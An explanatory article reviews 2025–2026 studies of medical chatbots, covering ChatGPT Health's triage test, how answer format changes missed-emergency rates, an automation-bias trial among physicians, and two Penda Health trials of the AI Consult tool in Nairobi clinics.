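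OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 vignettes in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). There were two vignettes for each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. The chatbot had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks or within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately.

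The researchers ran every vignette 16 times and collected 960 responses. They varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as a lack of insurance, and whether the vignette included a misleading remark. For example, the patient might add that a friend thought it was nothing serious.

In clear emergencies, 33 of 64 responses (51.6%) recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. When patients could safely stay at home, 64.8% of responses advised them to see a doctor, though none sent them to an emergency department.

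The 51.6% comes from only four vignettes about two conditions. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin, accounted for the other five. The published figures imply that all five came from the version with laboratory results, where the chatbot called the normal potassium and creatinine values "reassuring" in one explanation. Normal results that distract from the abnormal ones that matter are a familiar kind of confounding case. The chatbot missed no emergencies in a separate set of 128 responses to textbook cases, including stroke and severe allergic reactions.

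The misleading remarks did not cause the missed emergencies. They had a significant effect only in borderline cases, where physicians had accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency. In those cases, the share of recommendations that changed rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Just over half of the changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the changed recommendations were still acceptable. In MedMisBench, models were also much harder to mislead when the claim came from the patient.

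In one case, an irrelevant but true detail had a larger effect. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a crisis line number. For a 27-year-old man with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette described only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood tests, which don't make a suicidal patient safer. The replies still recommended seeing a professional promptly.

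An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company also said that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access to it at the time. The objection to the design is fair, because the test required the chatbot to choose a level even if it would normally have asked for more information.

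### The same cases in four formats

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the format mattered. The researchers gave the 60 vignettes, without the added remarks and other variations, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They changed the wording, the form of the answer, or both. A physician checked that the versions in a patient's own words kept the same facts and urgency.

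| Wording | Form of the answer | All 60 cases, acceptable answers | Four emergencies, rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own words | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than 6 percentage points, but the rate of missed emergencies tripled from the best format to the worst. The 16.7% is not directly comparable with ChatGPT Health's 51.6%, because the latter covers all 16 variations. ChatGPT Health had rated one of the four unvaried emergency vignettes too low.

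The free-text answers were often less dangerous than they looked from their scores. For the symptoms-only case of ketoacidosis, the models typically advised the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't test. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also acted as judges. They had to assign each answer one of four letters, and often classed this advice as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When the six models had to reply to the same message with a single letter, they chose the emergency department every time.

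The physician who audited a sample of the answers considered this kind of advice safe and disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department. The asthma case, which accounted for most of the missed emergencies, may therefore be unfair, though this is one physician's view and three others had agreed on the original answer key.

Free text can also make a model look better. In an earlier experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues with a different asthma case, three models chose the emergency department in at most 6 of 25 attempts when they had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when they could write freely. A missed-emergency rate from a single format is therefore poor evidence of how often a chatbot would miss emergencies in practice.

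About 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report. In a real conversation, the patient might check and write back, and the model could give a definite answer. The patient might also forget the condition, or remember only that the problem could wait until later in the day. Bean and colleagues' participants lost about half of the correct suggestions they received, so a plan with several conditions may be riskier than the physician rated it, but only a trial with users could measure that risk.

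More recent models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency* compared chatbots on written respiratory questions, again without users. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. In the 50 responses each model gave to high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

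Doctors should be better than the public at telling good suggestions from bad ones, but they may still rely too heavily on a machine's output, a tendency known as automation bias. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

According to NEJM Clinician's summary, the 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions if they wished. One group received suggestions without errors. For the other group, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors, in three of the six cases according to the newsletter AI-Rx. About 70% of each group consulted the suggestions. The doctors who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

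A test of the model alone would show how often it makes errors like these. The trial shows that doctors miss some of them, even when the doctors have been trained and using the model is optional. This matters because many proposals for safe use depend on a doctor checking the output.

Every doctor in the trial could consult a model, so the trial does not show that doctors would do better without one. The difference between the groups combines any accuracy lost in one group because of wrong suggestions with any gained in the other from correct ones. A third group with no suggestions would have separated the two effects.

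Errors in half the cases are also far more than one would expect from a good model. If a wrong suggestion lowers a doctor's score on that case by 20 points, the average score falls by 10 points when half of the suggestions are wrong, but by only 1 point when one in twenty is wrong. Rarer errors don't help the patient whose doctor receives a wrong suggestion, and they may be harder to catch because doctors stop looking for them.

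### A safety net in Nairobi clinics

Clinicians can also ignore correct advice, which was the larger problem at Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training followed by a supervised year. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), Penda and OpenAI studied AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one comes with advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must read it but doesn't have to follow it.

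Penda randomly chose about half of its clinicians at 15 clinics to receive the tool. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. For the other clinicians, the software ran the same checks but hid the results from them, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

During the first month, the clinicians who saw the red alerts resolved only slightly more of the problems than those who didn't. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts and found that most were good, but some clinicians were filling in their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicine, and the software was often too slow to be useful. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds, appointed clinicians to coach their colleagues, and showed each clinician how often they left a red alert unresolved. More clinicians then acted on the alerts. No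 set of vignettes would have revealed the late notes and slow software, which had little to do with GPT-4o's medical knowledge.

Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues report that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. These figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 55% to 48%.

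These are large benefits for clinics that see more than 1,000 patients a day, but the raters could judge only what the clinicians had written. AI Consult prompts clinicians to record missing details, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed larger reductions than the physicians' ratings did (19% for diagnosis and 22% for treatment), which is another reason to be careful with automated graders. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

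In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. iAfrica reports that two patients died during the study and that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts.

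### Whether patients got better

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured patient outcomes in a second trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for 14 days. Experts decided which patients had a treatment failure.

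Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The adjustment reverses the result, probably because the two groups' patients were divided differently among the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and those without it saw 401. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at the clinics where officers with the tool saw most of the patients, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was.

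This trial doesn't contradict the earlier one. Suppose that every treatment failure resulted from an error, and that the tool prevented 13% of failures, as it did for treatment errors. The failure rate would then fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. For two groups of $n$ patients with a failure rate of $p$, the margin of error for the difference is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 0.6 percentage points here, twice the expected benefit. A trial would need about 85,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and more once it allowed for patients sharing the same clinician. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000.

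Physicians in the earlier study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet treatment failed within two weeks for only one patient in fifty. Most of those errors evidently did no serious harm in that time. Many patients in primary care have infections that clear up whatever the clinician does. Reducing errors is still worthwhile, but fewer errors can't be taken to mean less harm unless the errors are also graded by severity.

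The officers with AI Consult wrote better notes, and experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge these officers' diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. The tool made no clear difference to whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotics, but average spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model.

A panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' decision justified in only 28.4%. Unlike in the earlier study, clinicians received no extra incentives to use the tool, which may have weakened its effect.

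Fourteen patients in the AI group died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the control group, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. With so few events, the trial could have missed a rare but serious harm. The tool also used a version of GPT-4o that was well behind the best models of the time. OpenAI reports that its models' HealthBench scores doubled between GPT-4o and o3.

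The trial could also have missed rare benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest. She credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She might have referred the child anyway, and one story can't show how often the tool helps like this. But if she had sent the baby home, the consequences might well have taken longer than 14 days to appear, in which case the trial would not have recorded a treatment failure.
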